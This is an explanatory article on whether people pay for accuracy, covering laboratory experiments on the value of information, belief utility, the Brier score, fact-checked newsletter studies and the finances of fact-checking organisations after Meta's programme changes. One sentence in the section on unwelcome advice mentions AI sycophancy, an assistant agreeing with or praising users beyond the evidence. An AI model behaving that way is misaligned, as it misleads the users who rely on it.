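# Do people pay for tools that make them more accurate? Evidence from fact-checking, forecasting and AI assistants

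## What it means to pay for accuracy

Fact-checking sites, courses in probability judgement, apps that label the political slant of news stories and prediction markets are all promoted as ways to form more accurate beliefs. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Companies that sell AI assistants often make a similar promise of accuracy. Economists and psychologists have used laboratory games, field experiments and records of card payments to study whether users will pay for it. The answer matters because companies have much more reason to invest in accuracy if it earns them more money than if their customers are really paying for reassurance or convenience.

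Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up, in money or effort, to get something. People can use a tool heavily without paying for it, and they can pay for it because it saves time or entertains them, or because an employer insists. Strictly speaking, demand for accuracy exists only when people pay because the tool makes them more accurate.

### What information is worth to a decision

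In the standard economic view, information has value only to the extent that it leads to better decisions. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) sets out this view before describing its failures. The instrumental value of information is the expected gain from the better decisions it leads to.

Suppose a buyer is about to purchase a house that has a 10% chance of a hidden fault costing $20,000. Without an inspection, the buyer will go ahead and lose $2,000 on average. An inspector who always finds the fault lets the buyer negotiate $20,000 off the price or buy a similar house elsewhere, so the inspection is worth up to $2,000. An inspector who finds half of such faults and raises no false alarms saves the buyer $1,000 on average, so that inspection is worth up to $1,000. If the buyer has already signed a contract with no way out and would make the same repairs anyway,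 the inspection can't change a decision, so even a perfectly accurate one has no instrumental value.

These figures are for a buyer who cares only about the average outcome. A buyer who worries about a large bill might reasonably pay more. The value of an inspection also depends on the chance of a fault, not just on accuracy. If that chance is 1%, the same flawless inspection is worth $200.

Real buyers respond to this logic, though weakly. Hoffman (2016), in *How Is Information Valued?*, asked people who worked in internet businesses to guess the prices of real domain names and the quality of real websites, and paid them for correct answers. Participants could buy imperfect hints, but they underpaid for valuable hints and overpaid for the others. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, also found in the laboratory that people undervalued high-quality information,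 and that they had a disproportionate preference for information that might settle a question for certain. A large improvement in a tool's accuracy may therefore add only a little to what customers will pay.

The same pattern appears when people buy help with a task instead of a piece of information. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2022) showed 1,465 participants images of arithmetic equations and paid them for judging correctly whether more of the equations were right or wrong. Participants could bid for an easier version of the task, either a shorter one with 10 equations instead of 100 or a clearer one with 100 equations and an overwhelming majority. The shorter version raised the chance of a correct answer by 19 percentage points and the clearer one by 26. Each extra dollar of prize money should therefore have raised bids by about 19 cents for the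 shorter version and 26 cents for the clearer one. In the first round, bids for the shorter version rose by 10 cents per dollar, and bids for the clearer one did not rise at all. In the second round, after practice and (for some participants) feedback on their own results, bids for both rose by 3 cents per dollar.

Comparing people's bids when the prize is large and when it is small isolates how much they think the tool helps. Somebody might bid low because they find a tool annoying, but the annoyance should be the same whatever the size of the prize. In another experiment, Bronchetti and colleagues let 2,306 people bid for reminder emails about a paid survey, and estimated that participants underestimated the reminders' effect by 84%.

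### When the truth is unwelcome

People use information to make decisions, but they also care about what they believe. Belief utility is the pleasure or discomfort of holding a belief, apart from any decision it affects. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in, and describes a trade-off, usually unconscious, between accuracy and desirability. Confidence feels better than doubt and can help a person persist with a hard project, but favoring it over accuracy sometimes leads to worse decisions.

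If belief utility counts, a person may rationally turn down free information. For example, a medical test might improve a patient's decisions by $50 on average but carry a 10% chance of news so distressing that the patient would pay $1,000 not to hear it. The expected distress is $100, so unless good news would bring enough relief to make up the $50 difference, the patient is better off without the test, even if it is free.

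Some people pay to avoid information that may be unwelcome. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, who offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the type 1 result, and 16% did so for type 2, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants thought was more serious. Bénabou and Tirole cite two experiments in which participants received partial feedback on their IQ or their looks and then bid to learn their exact rank. Those who had heard good news were willing to pay, while those who had heard bad news would, on average, have needed to be paid to find out. A 1967 study that Golman and colleagues recount found a similar pattern in effort. Smokers listening to speeches through static worked harder at a button that cleared the noise when the speaker denied a link between smoking and cancer.

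This is easy to overstate. Even for the more frightening herpes test, 84% of participants did not pay to stay ignorant. Curiosity can also lead people to seek information, and in experiments people have paid for facts that could not affect any choice they faced. Golman and colleagues reserve the term "active" avoidance for people who know the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Someone who doesn't buy a $15 subscription may think it costs too much.

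It is less clear whether people are more willing to pay for advice that agrees with them. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026), 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar in which most balls were green. A computerised adviser gave them free advice, and they then chose whether to buy more. They bought no more advice from advisers that had named the expected colour than from those that had contradicted it. But participants had no emotional attachment to the colour they expected. Bregolin and colleagues cite a trial of financial advice in which participants rated the advice more highly when it matched the strategy they already favoured. Experiments on sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports, study the same problem on topics people care about.

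### Why demand can fall short of what accuracy is worth

A person who wants the truth may still pay less for it than it is worth to them, or to society. One reason is that buyers often cannot judge accuracy even after they have used the product. Home buyers usually discover a hidden fault eventually, but a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the treatment was necessary. Economists call services of this kind credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines them as goods and services where the expert knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families, the people best able to judge the advice.

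Reputation seems to be a weak remedy. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) ran a market experiment with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for inadequate service greatly improved the results, while letting them build a reputation did little. Without liability, competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient. The jar experiment suggests why customers are bad at policing quality. Each adviser was equally likely to be perfect or to be right only half the time. Because seven in ten balls were green, an adviser who said "blue" was more likely to be defective. Participants should have lowered their estimate of the chance that the adviser was perfect from 50% to 38%, which was low enough to make further advice worthless. About half did not revise their opinion of the adviser.

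Overconfidence also reduces demand, because people who think they already know the answer see no need for help. In the house example, a buyer who puts the risk of a fault at 2% when it is 10% will pay no more than $400 for an inspection worth $2,000. Professionals often make such errors. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which American finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the annual return on the S&P 500 share index. The ranges contained it 33% of the time. In an earlier version of the domain-name study, *How is Information (Under-) Valued?*, Hoffman found that more overconfident participants bought less information. But participants still underpaid after Hoffman adjusted the value of the information for overconfidence.

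Finally, accurate beliefs partly benefit other people. Someone who skips an HIV test may infect a partner, as Golman and colleagues point out, and the price of the test doesn't reflect the partner's health. Politics is the extreme case, because a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who is wrong about, say, trade policy is hardly harmed by the mistake. Bénabou and Tirole add that political convictions also have social uses, so changing one's mind can harm a person more than being wrong does. News readers seem to behave this way. Chopra, Haaland and Roth found that readers who came to think an outlet more likely to make false claims did not reduce their demand for it. Society might gain a good deal from better-informed voters even though few voters would pay to be better informed.

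### Calibration and the Brier score

Buyers could judge accuracy more easily if sellers kept score, and there are well-established ways to score forecasts and other statements of probability. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance will come true. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

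Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Monday and 20% on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. The forecasts were off by 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these errors gives 0.09 and 0.04, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. A lower score is better, and someone who said 50% on both days would score 0.25. If it had also rained on Tuesday, the first forecaster would have scored 0.365.

The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. That was the purpose of Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging. (Brier's original formula also counts the gap for "no rain", which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

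Good calibration alone is not worth much. In Brier's example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Always saying 30% scores 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better, while the ten actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored 0.19. A customer who wants to make better decisions needs forecasts that are calibrated and differ from case to case. Checking this takes a long record of probability forecasts about events whose outcomes everyone can see, which few products that promise accuracy provide.

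### Who pays, and how to tell why

Tools are often funded by a third-party payer, meaning someone other than the user, such as a platform, advertiser, employer or donor. A mortgage lender that orders a house valuation is paying for an accurate estimate of what its collateral is worth, whether or not the buyer wants to know. An employer who bears the cost of staff mistakes may value accuracy more than the staff do, while an advertiser mainly wants an audience. The source of the money can also affect the advice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite research in which the rate of caesarean births rose and fell with the fees that health insurance programmes paid for them. A large contract from a third party is therefore evidence of what the payer wants, but weak evidence of what users would buy for themselves.

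Evidence about users themselves varies in quality. The table ranks it from weakest to strongest as evidence that people will pay.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of attitudes | People say they value accuracy | Saying so costs nothing |
| Stated intentions | The price people think they would pay | No money changes hands |
| Choices with real stakes | What people actually give up | Sums are often small and settings artificial |
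| Revenue and renewals | Customers pay in ordinary life | Motives stay hidden, and some customers forget to cancel |

The gap between stated and real payments is moderate for ordinary products. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. They overstated more for expensive products and specialty goods, so what people say they would pay for a niche app or a training course should be treated with extra caution.

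To measure real willingness to pay, experimenters often ask participants to name a maximum price, then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below the stated maximum, the participant must buy at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Participants do best to name their true maximum, because a higher figure risks a purchase they don't want at that price and a lower one risks missing a price they would have accepted.

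Revenue comes from real customers, but renewals can overstate how much they value a product. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examined payments to ten large American subscription services, including newspapers and entertainment. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer usually has to enter the new details to keep a subscription going. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. Einav and colleagues estimated that inertia raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average if the cause was inattention, and by 120% if it was the trouble of cancelling. The effect ranged from 14% to more than 200% across services.

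Even a customer who actively renews may be paying for a pleasant design or a sense of being well informed. To find out whether accuracy is the reason, a researcher has to change only the product's accuracy and see whether demand changes. The experiments that offered voters a fact-checked newsletter took this approach.

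## An experiment: offering voters fact-checked news

In early 2021 the US Congress was debating President Joe Biden's economic relief plan, which included $1,400 payments to Americans. *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2021) used the debate to test whether people want a news product more when someone checks it for errors. The economists recruited 8,399 people who had voted for Biden and offered them a free weekly newsletter about the plan. The *Journal of Public Economics* published the study in 2022.

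For most participants, the newsletter would contain the week's top three stories about the plan from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. A randomly chosen half of the participants also read that the researchers would fact-check every story and flag any inaccuracies. The other half received the same offer without that promise. In one of the study's four waves, some participants were instead offered stories from Fox News, a right-leaning channel. Other variants described the plan differently, drew attention to its financial effects or replaced news with opinion pieces, but none of these changes altered the effect of fact-checking much.

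The researchers measured demand by whether participants said yes to the newsletter. Those who did received a link at the end of the survey and didn't have to give an email address. The stories were the same in both versions, so a reader uninterested in the fact-checks could ignore them. Someone who cared only about accuracy should therefore have wanted the checked version at least as much as the unchecked one.

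Among participants who received the offer without fact-checking, 59% expected an error in at least one of the three MSNBC stories, and 95% had at least some trust in the researchers' ability to check them. They overestimated how common errors were, expecting them in 30% of MSNBC stories, while the researchers found errors in two out of 21.

### Who wanted the fact-checked version

Only 56% of participants passed a simple attention check, and the main results cover the 4,667 who did. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if fact-checking had no effect.

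| Newsletter | Participants | Sign-ups without fact-checking | Change with fact-checking | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | All | 49.7% | +1.4 points | 0.38 |
| MSNBC | Very liberal | 59.7% | −6.2 points | 0.02 |
| MSNBC | Everyone else | 45.0% | +4.5 points | 0.02 |
| Fox News | All | 34.3% | +10.0 points | 0.02 |
| Fox News | Very liberal | 38.4% | +6.4 points | 0.42 |
| Fox News | Everyone else | 32.9% | +9.5 points | 0.06 |

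Fact-checking made the MSNBC newsletter seem more accurate, by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), but hardly changed the total number of sign-ups. Participants who called themselves "very liberal", about a third of the sample, became less likely to sign up, while the rest became more likely to. Both groups thought fact-checking improved accuracy by similar amounts, so the drop among very liberal participants was not simply due to doubts about whether the checks would work. Chopra and colleagues call the other group moderates, but about nine in ten of them described themselves as liberal.

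The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which readers value accurate news because it helps them make decisions, and also value news that supports what they already think because it pleases them (belief utility). Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the relief plan is good, and thinks that if it were bad, MSNBC would still make it look good half the time. Fact-checking would then expose a false but pleasing story 10% of the time. If avoiding a mistake is worth $10 to this reader and a pleasing story is worth $4, fact-checking adds 10% of the $6 difference, or 60 cents, to the newsletter's value. If a pleasing story is worth $15, fact-checking lowers the newsletter's value by 50 cents.

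Both motives give a Biden voter a reason to want Fox News fact-checked. Such a voter expects Fox's errors to make the plan look bad, so having them flagged is both useful and pleasant. The 10-point increase for Fox is therefore weak evidence of demand for accuracy, since some Democrats may just have liked the idea of seeing Fox corrected. The study concludes that fact-checking raised demand for the Fox newsletter among all Democrats, but only 164 very liberal participants received that offer, too few to be sure the finding holds for them.

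The split between very liberal participants and the rest also needs some caution, because the plans the researchers registered before collecting data did not include dividing participants by strength of ideology or dropping the inattentive ones. An earlier draft, *The Demand for Fact-Checking* (2021), reports an average increase of 0.3 points, on a base of 55.6%, among everyone who received the MSNBC offer. The average effect is therefore small with or without the inattentive participants. The opposite responses are statistically clear among attentive participants (p = 0.001 for the difference), but they need a replication that specifies the comparison in advance.

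Readers may also infer something from a fact-check label besides how accurate the newsletter is. Participants who read the promise expected, if anything, fewer errors from the underlying source, so the label does not seem to have made the source look unreliable. Overconfidence is not a good explanation either, because it could make the checks seem unnecessary but would give readers no reason to turn down the newsletter. It is harder to rule out that the label had a political meaning. Very liberal participants rated the checked newsletter as slightly less left-wing (p = 0.08), and some may have declined it because they expected it to support their side less.

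The researchers asked 65 academics who study the media or behavioural economics to predict the experiment's results. The average forecasts were close to the actual results, but individual forecasts missed by an average of seven percentage points.

### How readers weigh accuracy against agreement

A later study, *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024, Economic Journal), varied political slant directly. It used two Boston Herald articles about the same official estimates. The Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress non-partisan analysis of bills, had estimated that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. One article reported only the job losses, while the other reported both figures. All participants saw both estimates. Half then learned about the one-sided article and half about the balanced one.

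A second experiment slanted the news the other way. It used two Herald articles about versions of a Republican health plan. Both reported that the plan would leave over 20 million more people uninsured, but one left out that it would cut the deficit by over $100 billion. About 5,000 Biden and Trump voters took part across the two experiments. They could sign up for a month of free weekly newsletters with the Herald's top three stories on economic policy.

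The next table compares participants who learned about a one-sided article with those who learned about the balanced one. Changes in perceived accuracy and in perceived slant towards the participant's own side are in standard deviations.

| Voters | Direction of slant | Perceived accuracy | Slant towards own side | Sign-ups after balanced article | Change after one-sided article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
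| Biden | Right | −0.90 | −0.85 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Left | −0.72 | +0.31 | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | −0.27 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump | Right | −0.17 | +0.49 | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) |

Biden voters thought slant in either direction made the Herald much less accurate. Their demand clearly fell only when the slant was to the right, whereas a concern for accuracy alone should have reduced it by similar amounts in both experiments. A left-wing slant did not attract them, as it should have if they cared only about agreement. The evidence for Trump voters is less clear, because a right-wing slant hardly lowered their opinion of the Herald's accuracy. A concern for accuracy alone could therefore explain part of the difference in their responses to the two slants.

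Chopra and colleagues measured the two motives with a model in which people sign up if the newsletter appeals to them enough. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived accuracy adds 0.241 to that appeal, and the same increase in slant towards the reader's side adds 0.345. People who like a newspaper may also rate it as more accurate, which would distort a simple comparison. The model therefore uses only the differences in perception that came from randomly assigning people to articles.

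Among Biden voters, a left-wing slant lowers the newsletter's appeal by 0.17 because the newsletter seems less accurate (0.72 × 0.241) and raises it by 0.11 because the newsletter is more agreeable (0.305 × 0.345), for a net loss of only about 0.07. A right-wing slant lowers its appeal through both effects, by about 0.51 in total.

Accuracy's share of the total weight is 0.241 divided by 0.586, or 41%. The margin of error is wide enough that the true weights could be equal. The estimated share was 35% for Biden voters and 58% for Trump voters, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differ. Among Biden voters without a college degree, agreement accounted for almost all of the demand, while those with a degree gave the two motives more equal weight. The researchers had not planned that comparison.

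These weights are in units of perception, so they don't translate into a price. They also cover only one kind of inaccuracy, leaving out an inconvenient figure, as the slanted Herald articles did. Readers might react more strongly to a newspaper that invents figures.

### False claims at CNN

An earlier experiment by the same team did test the effect of false reporting. In *Do People Value More Informative News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019) told 2,081 Americans that the CIA had recently extracted a spy from Russia because of media speculation about its sources. Some news outlets had falsely reported that the CIA feared President Donald Trump would mishandle secrets. A random group then learned that CNN was one of these outlets. Everyone could then choose to read a free CNN article about the impeachment inquiry into Trump.

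Demand did not fall. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.8. But the information raised participants' estimate of the chance that a CNN article about Trump would contain false claims by only 2.8 percentage points. A change that small should have only a small effect on demand, and the experiment could easily have missed a fall of two or three points.

In a more surprising result from the same paper, participants who learned that the New York Times had reported both of the budget office's main findings on a health plan became 3.5 percentage points less likely to want another of its articles, a fall of 13%. In a second sample, with different articles, the fall was 4.7 points. The 2024 study, which replaced this paper, does not support so strong a conclusion, because none of its groups was significantly keener on a slanted Herald than on a balanced one.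 Its comparison is also cleaner, because everyone learned something about how the Herald had covered the estimates, while the comparison group in the New York Times experiment learned nothing about that newspaper's coverage.

### From free sign-ups to money

None of these participants had to pay for the news. To find out whether sign-ups predict spending, the 2024 study offered 298 people a free newsletter of New York Times stories and asked what they would pay for a year's subscription to the paper, with real money at stake. People who wanted the newsletter were willing to pay 26% more for the subscription than people who didn't. In a similar test in 2019, the correlation between wanting a free article and willingness to pay for a three-month subscription was 0.3, so one accounted for about 9% of the variation in the other.

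People who want a newspaper's free articles also tend to value a subscription more, but that doesn't establish that fact-checking would change what they pay. A free offer only separates people who think a newsletter is worth the bother from people who don't. Someone who would pay $1 for an unchecked newsletter and $3 for a checked one would accept either for free, so the experiment would record no change. The small average effect of fact-checking could therefore hide an increase in value among people who already wanted the newsletter. The fall in demand among very liberal participants is harder to dismiss, because fewer of them wanted the checked version even for free.

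Chopra and colleagues point out that the results might have been different for Republicans, or for news about how well COVID-19 vaccines work, where readers have more reason to care about accuracy.

In the summer of 2024, *The Effect of Feedback on News-Verification Demand*, by Trujano-Ochoa and Gloria, tested 195 university students in Mexico City on 50 real headlines, half of them true. Students earned 10 pesos (about 55 US cents) for each headline they classified correctly, and could bid up to 5 pesos for a check that was always right. The researchers drew the price at random to encourage students to bid what the check was worth to them.

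Students who received no feedback classified 62% of headlines correctly. A perfect check would raise this to 100%, so it was worth 38% of 10 pesos, or 3.8 pesos. They bid 2.81 pesos on average, about three-quarters of its value. Students who received feedback on their own accuracy bid 67% of the check's value, and those who received feedback on other students' accuracy bid 61%. All three groups underestimated their own accuracy, so overconfidence does not explain why they bid less than the check was worth.

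The average bids may not show how much students valued the check, because students who bid at random between 0 and 5 pesos would average 2.5, which is close to what all three groups bid. A better test would vary the check's accuracy and measure whether bids change with it. For a student who is right 60% of the time, a perfect check is worth 4 pesos and a check that is right 80% of the time is worth 2. A check that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the student would do just as well without it. Laboratory work by Ambuehl and Li suggests that bids would rise less steeply than these values. They also found that people have a preference for certainty, which should have made a perfect check especially attractive, yet the Mexican students bid less than it was worth.

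Political loyalty had less effect than in the American newsletter experiments. Students bid 0.14 pesos more to check political headlines than non-political ones, although they were no worse at classifying them. Government supporters bid more overall than students who neither supported nor opposed the government, but they did not bid less to check headlines that favoured the government, which they might have done to protect their beliefs. This is only one experiment with a small student sample, but it suggests that people protect their beliefs less when mistakes cost them money.

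Feedback on their own accuracy had no clear effect on the Mexican students' bids, but it did affect choices in a larger American study. Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024), in *Fake News*, asked 2,413 people to judge 20 headlines and told half of them, after the first ten, how many they had got right. Participants also divided an imaginary $1,000 between consumer goods, health insurance and "misinformation insurance", a service such as fact-checking. Those who learned they had done badly allocated more to this insurance. The feedback may have worked by correcting overconfidence, since the Americans had overestimated their ability and the Mexican students had not. However, the Americans were not spending real money.

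Money can also motivate people to do their own checking. In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), researchers showed participants posts on a simulated social media site. They offered some participants $1 for each post they judged correctly, and others $1 for each post they checked with a reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared. The incentives improved both people's judgement and their use of checks. News readers rarely earn anything for being right, so they would probably pay less for fact-checking than bids in experiments that reward accuracy suggest.

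## Fact-checking organisations: large audiences, few paying readers

Fact-checking organisations investigate claims made by politicians or shared on social media, then publish a verdict with the evidence. Some belong to newspapers or broadcasters, but most are small non-profits, and nearly all let anyone read their work for free. Their finances therefore show who will pay for accuracy when readers don't have to.

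The fullest figures come from a yearly survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit. The network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, more than three-quarters of its members. About three in four had a budget under $500,000. In 2025, 96.4% had no paywall, and the rest restricted only some of their fact-checks.

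While 62% of fact-checking organisations said their audience had grown in 2025, 45.3% said their revenue had fallen. Only 22.6% considered their finances sustainable, and 8.8% said they were in crisis, which could mean trouble paying staff.

A growing audience is weak evidence that people would pay. When asked for the best ways to reach new people, 72.3% of organisations chose short videos and only 14.6% chose newsletters. People scrolling through TikTok watch a clip for a few seconds, which gives the fact-checker little chance to ask them for money.

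### Where the money comes from

The two largest sources of revenue are grants and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which pays fact-checkers to rate posts. The International Fact-Checking Network asked each organisation to divide its revenue between sources so that the shares added up to 100%. But the published averages add up to 128% for 2025, and to 172% in the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025). The most likely reason is that the average for each source leaves out some organisations that received nothing from it. The table therefore also shows the figures scaled down to total 100%.

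| Source of revenue | 2024, as published | 2025, as published | 2024, scaled | 2025, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 45.3% | 46.2% | 26% | 36% |
| Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% | 26% | 27% |
| TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% | 7% | 4% |
| Donations or memberships | 8.9% | 4.8% | 5% | 4% |
| Advertising | 8.8% | 6.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Training services | 7.1% | 6.4% | 4% | 5% |
| All other sources | 44.8% | 25.3% | 26% | 20% |

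The published figures suggest that organisations became much less dependent on Meta in 2025, but the scaled figures, though crudely corrected, show hardly any change. Other survey answers support the lower figure for 2025. About 56% of organisations took part in Meta's programme, and those that said how much they relied on it got roughly half their revenue from it on average, which works out at about 28% across the whole sample. All these averages give small and large organisations equal weight, so they don't show how the industry's total income divides up.

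Donations and memberships are the closest thing to payment by readers, and they supply about 5% of fact-checkers' income. It is unclear whether donors are paying to be more accurate themselves. They could read the fact-checks for free, so they are paying to keep the organisation going, and some may mainly want other people's mistakes corrected. That would fit the newsletter experiments, in which Democrats wanted fact-checking of Fox News more than of MSNBC.

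Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, shows how organisations come to rely on donors. For several years it received over a third of its income from big technology companies. When Google stopped its funding, Full Fact asked its supporters for monthly payments.

### What Meta was buying

Meta started its programme in 2016. Fact-checkers certified by the network examine posts that may be false and rate them on the evidence. Meta then decides whether to show the post to fewer people, attach more information to it or notify those who shared it, according to LatamChequea (2026), a group of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations. Meta doesn't delete posts because of a rating.

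Meta is the customer in this arrangement. Facebook users don't choose the fact-checks or pay for them, and many presumably don't want their own posts labelled false. Meta also sets its own tools and rules, according to Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. He told PolitiFact that Meta "always held the cards".

Meta's reasons for paying fact-checkers could change even if users' wishes did not. On January 7, 2025, it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. The announcement came shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, which suggests that politics also influenced the decision. In a survey after the announcement, nearly two-thirds of American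 adults supported having independent fact-checkers review social media posts, though saying so did not require them to pay.

Meta's replacement is Community Notes, which lets volunteers add context to posts and is modelled on a system at the social network X. Each note must link to a source. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, and adding a note doesn't reduce how many people see the post. Volunteers can't add notes to advertisements, which are what Meta's customers pay for. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* reports that testing began in March 2025. About three weeks later Meta started publishing notes and closed the American fact-checking programme.

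By September 2025, about 70,000 contributors had written only 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 6% of them. A year later there were 1.4 million contributors, and Meta said that notes were appearing on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks once had.

But the volunteers mostly don't cover the falsehoods that professional fact-checkers do. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of AFP, a French news agency, had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X that the bureau had checked. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. The comparison covers a single bureau's choice of posts and doesn't measure whether the notes are accurate. But it suggests that volunteers, who write about whatever interests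 them, are a poor substitute for paying someone to check the most harmful claims.

Community Notes also benefits from fact-checking that Meta no longer pays for in the United States. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its content decisions, found that fact-checkers are among the sources that notes cite most often. The Board warned in March 2026 that cutting support for fact-checkers would leave the volunteers who write notes with fewer reliable sources. Any grants and donations that keep fact-checkers going therefore also benefit Meta.

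### What remains outside the United States

Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries, although the network had expected the programme to end worldwide by 2026. On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Fourteen organisations take part in the fact-checking programme across the region, and their work continues during the test, when the public can't see the notes. Meta plans to publish notes and move away from fact-checking there once it is confident that the system works, but it has not set a date. Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, is not part of the test.

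The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). In November, the Mexican fact-checking organisation Verificado (2026) published an appeal in which fact-checkers from 20 countries asked platforms, governments and funders of journalism, all third-party payers, for support.

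Governments can also push platforms to fact-check. Under pressure from the European Union, Meta and TikTok agreed in August 2026 to check misinformation about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*). Nearly 100 people had died there after a surge in July. In such cases, a platform may provide fact-checks because regulators want them, regardless of whether its users would pay for them.

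### Closures and survivors

The loss of American funding has so far caused a modest decline in the number of fact-checkers. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, keeps a worldwide count. Its *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) found that nearly 160 projects, about a third of the total, were in Meta's programme in early 2025. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted more than 30 closures and 10 openings during 2025, a net loss of 23. There were 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but more than twice as many as at the end of 2016.

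The damage is worse than the number of active projects suggests, because a project still counts as active after cutting most of its staff. In the network's survey, 38.3% of organisations said they had reduced their full-time staff in 2025, up from 14.9% the year before. In the first five months of 2025, fact-checkers also published about 38,000 articles with a tag that helps search engines find fact-checks, 6% fewer than in the same months of 2024.

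Some fact-checkers had said they would continue whatever happened to their funding. Steve Hayes, the chief executive of The Dispatch, a conservative American news site, wrote in 2025 that it had started checking facts because the work was important, not because of Meta's programme or to make a lot of money. By June 2026, its fact-check section had published only one article since October 2025. Hayes said other Dispatch articles had included fact-checks and that he hoped to restart the section soon.

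Even a newspaper with paying subscribers may not keep a fact-checking column. Glenn Kessler, who wrote The Washington Post's Fact Checker, took a buyout in July 2025, and the paper dropped the column after almost 20 years. Subscribers paid for the whole newspaper, so their payments did not show how much they valued the column.

### Selling verification to companies and governments

Logically, a British company founded in 2017, tried to build a large business on verification. It combined human fact-checkers with software and raised nearly £30 million from investors. In 2021 it announced partnerships in Britain with TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, according to BusinessCloud. Its fact-checking arm, Logically Facts, depended heavily on platforms. Its *Ethics & Transparency* page listed only Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as each supplying more than 5% of its income in 2022.

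Logically also won contracts worth millions of pounds from public bodies and private companies, according to BeBeez (2025). Over time it shifted from checking facts for the public to helping governments and companies detect threats to their reputations. On its website, it promised to find risks "before they become crises or lost opportunities".

That was not enough to save the company after Meta and TikTok ended their contracts. The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2025), an official insolvency notice, records that administrators took over on June 27, 2025. In a prearranged deal, they sold the technology, brand and main assets to Kreatur, a company run by a former Logically director and early investor. UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reports that the sale preserved more than 50 full-time jobs. Logically Facts stopped publishing.

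People close to the company disagree about what went wrong. An unnamed source told the Times of India that fact-checking for platforms "was not an attractive business" and that Logically had been winding it down in favour of corporate and government clients. Former employees blamed strategic mistakes, according to a column in The Spectator Australia. The collapse shows the danger of relying on two large customers, but others might still pay for verification.

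The services that Logically moved towards also offer buyers something different from a fact-check. A drug company that pays for warnings about vaccine rumours probably already knows that the rumours are false. It wants to know what other people believe so that it can respond before it loses sales. It therefore has a good financial reason to pay for accurate information about rumours, but its payments are not evidence that people who believe the rumours want to be corrected.

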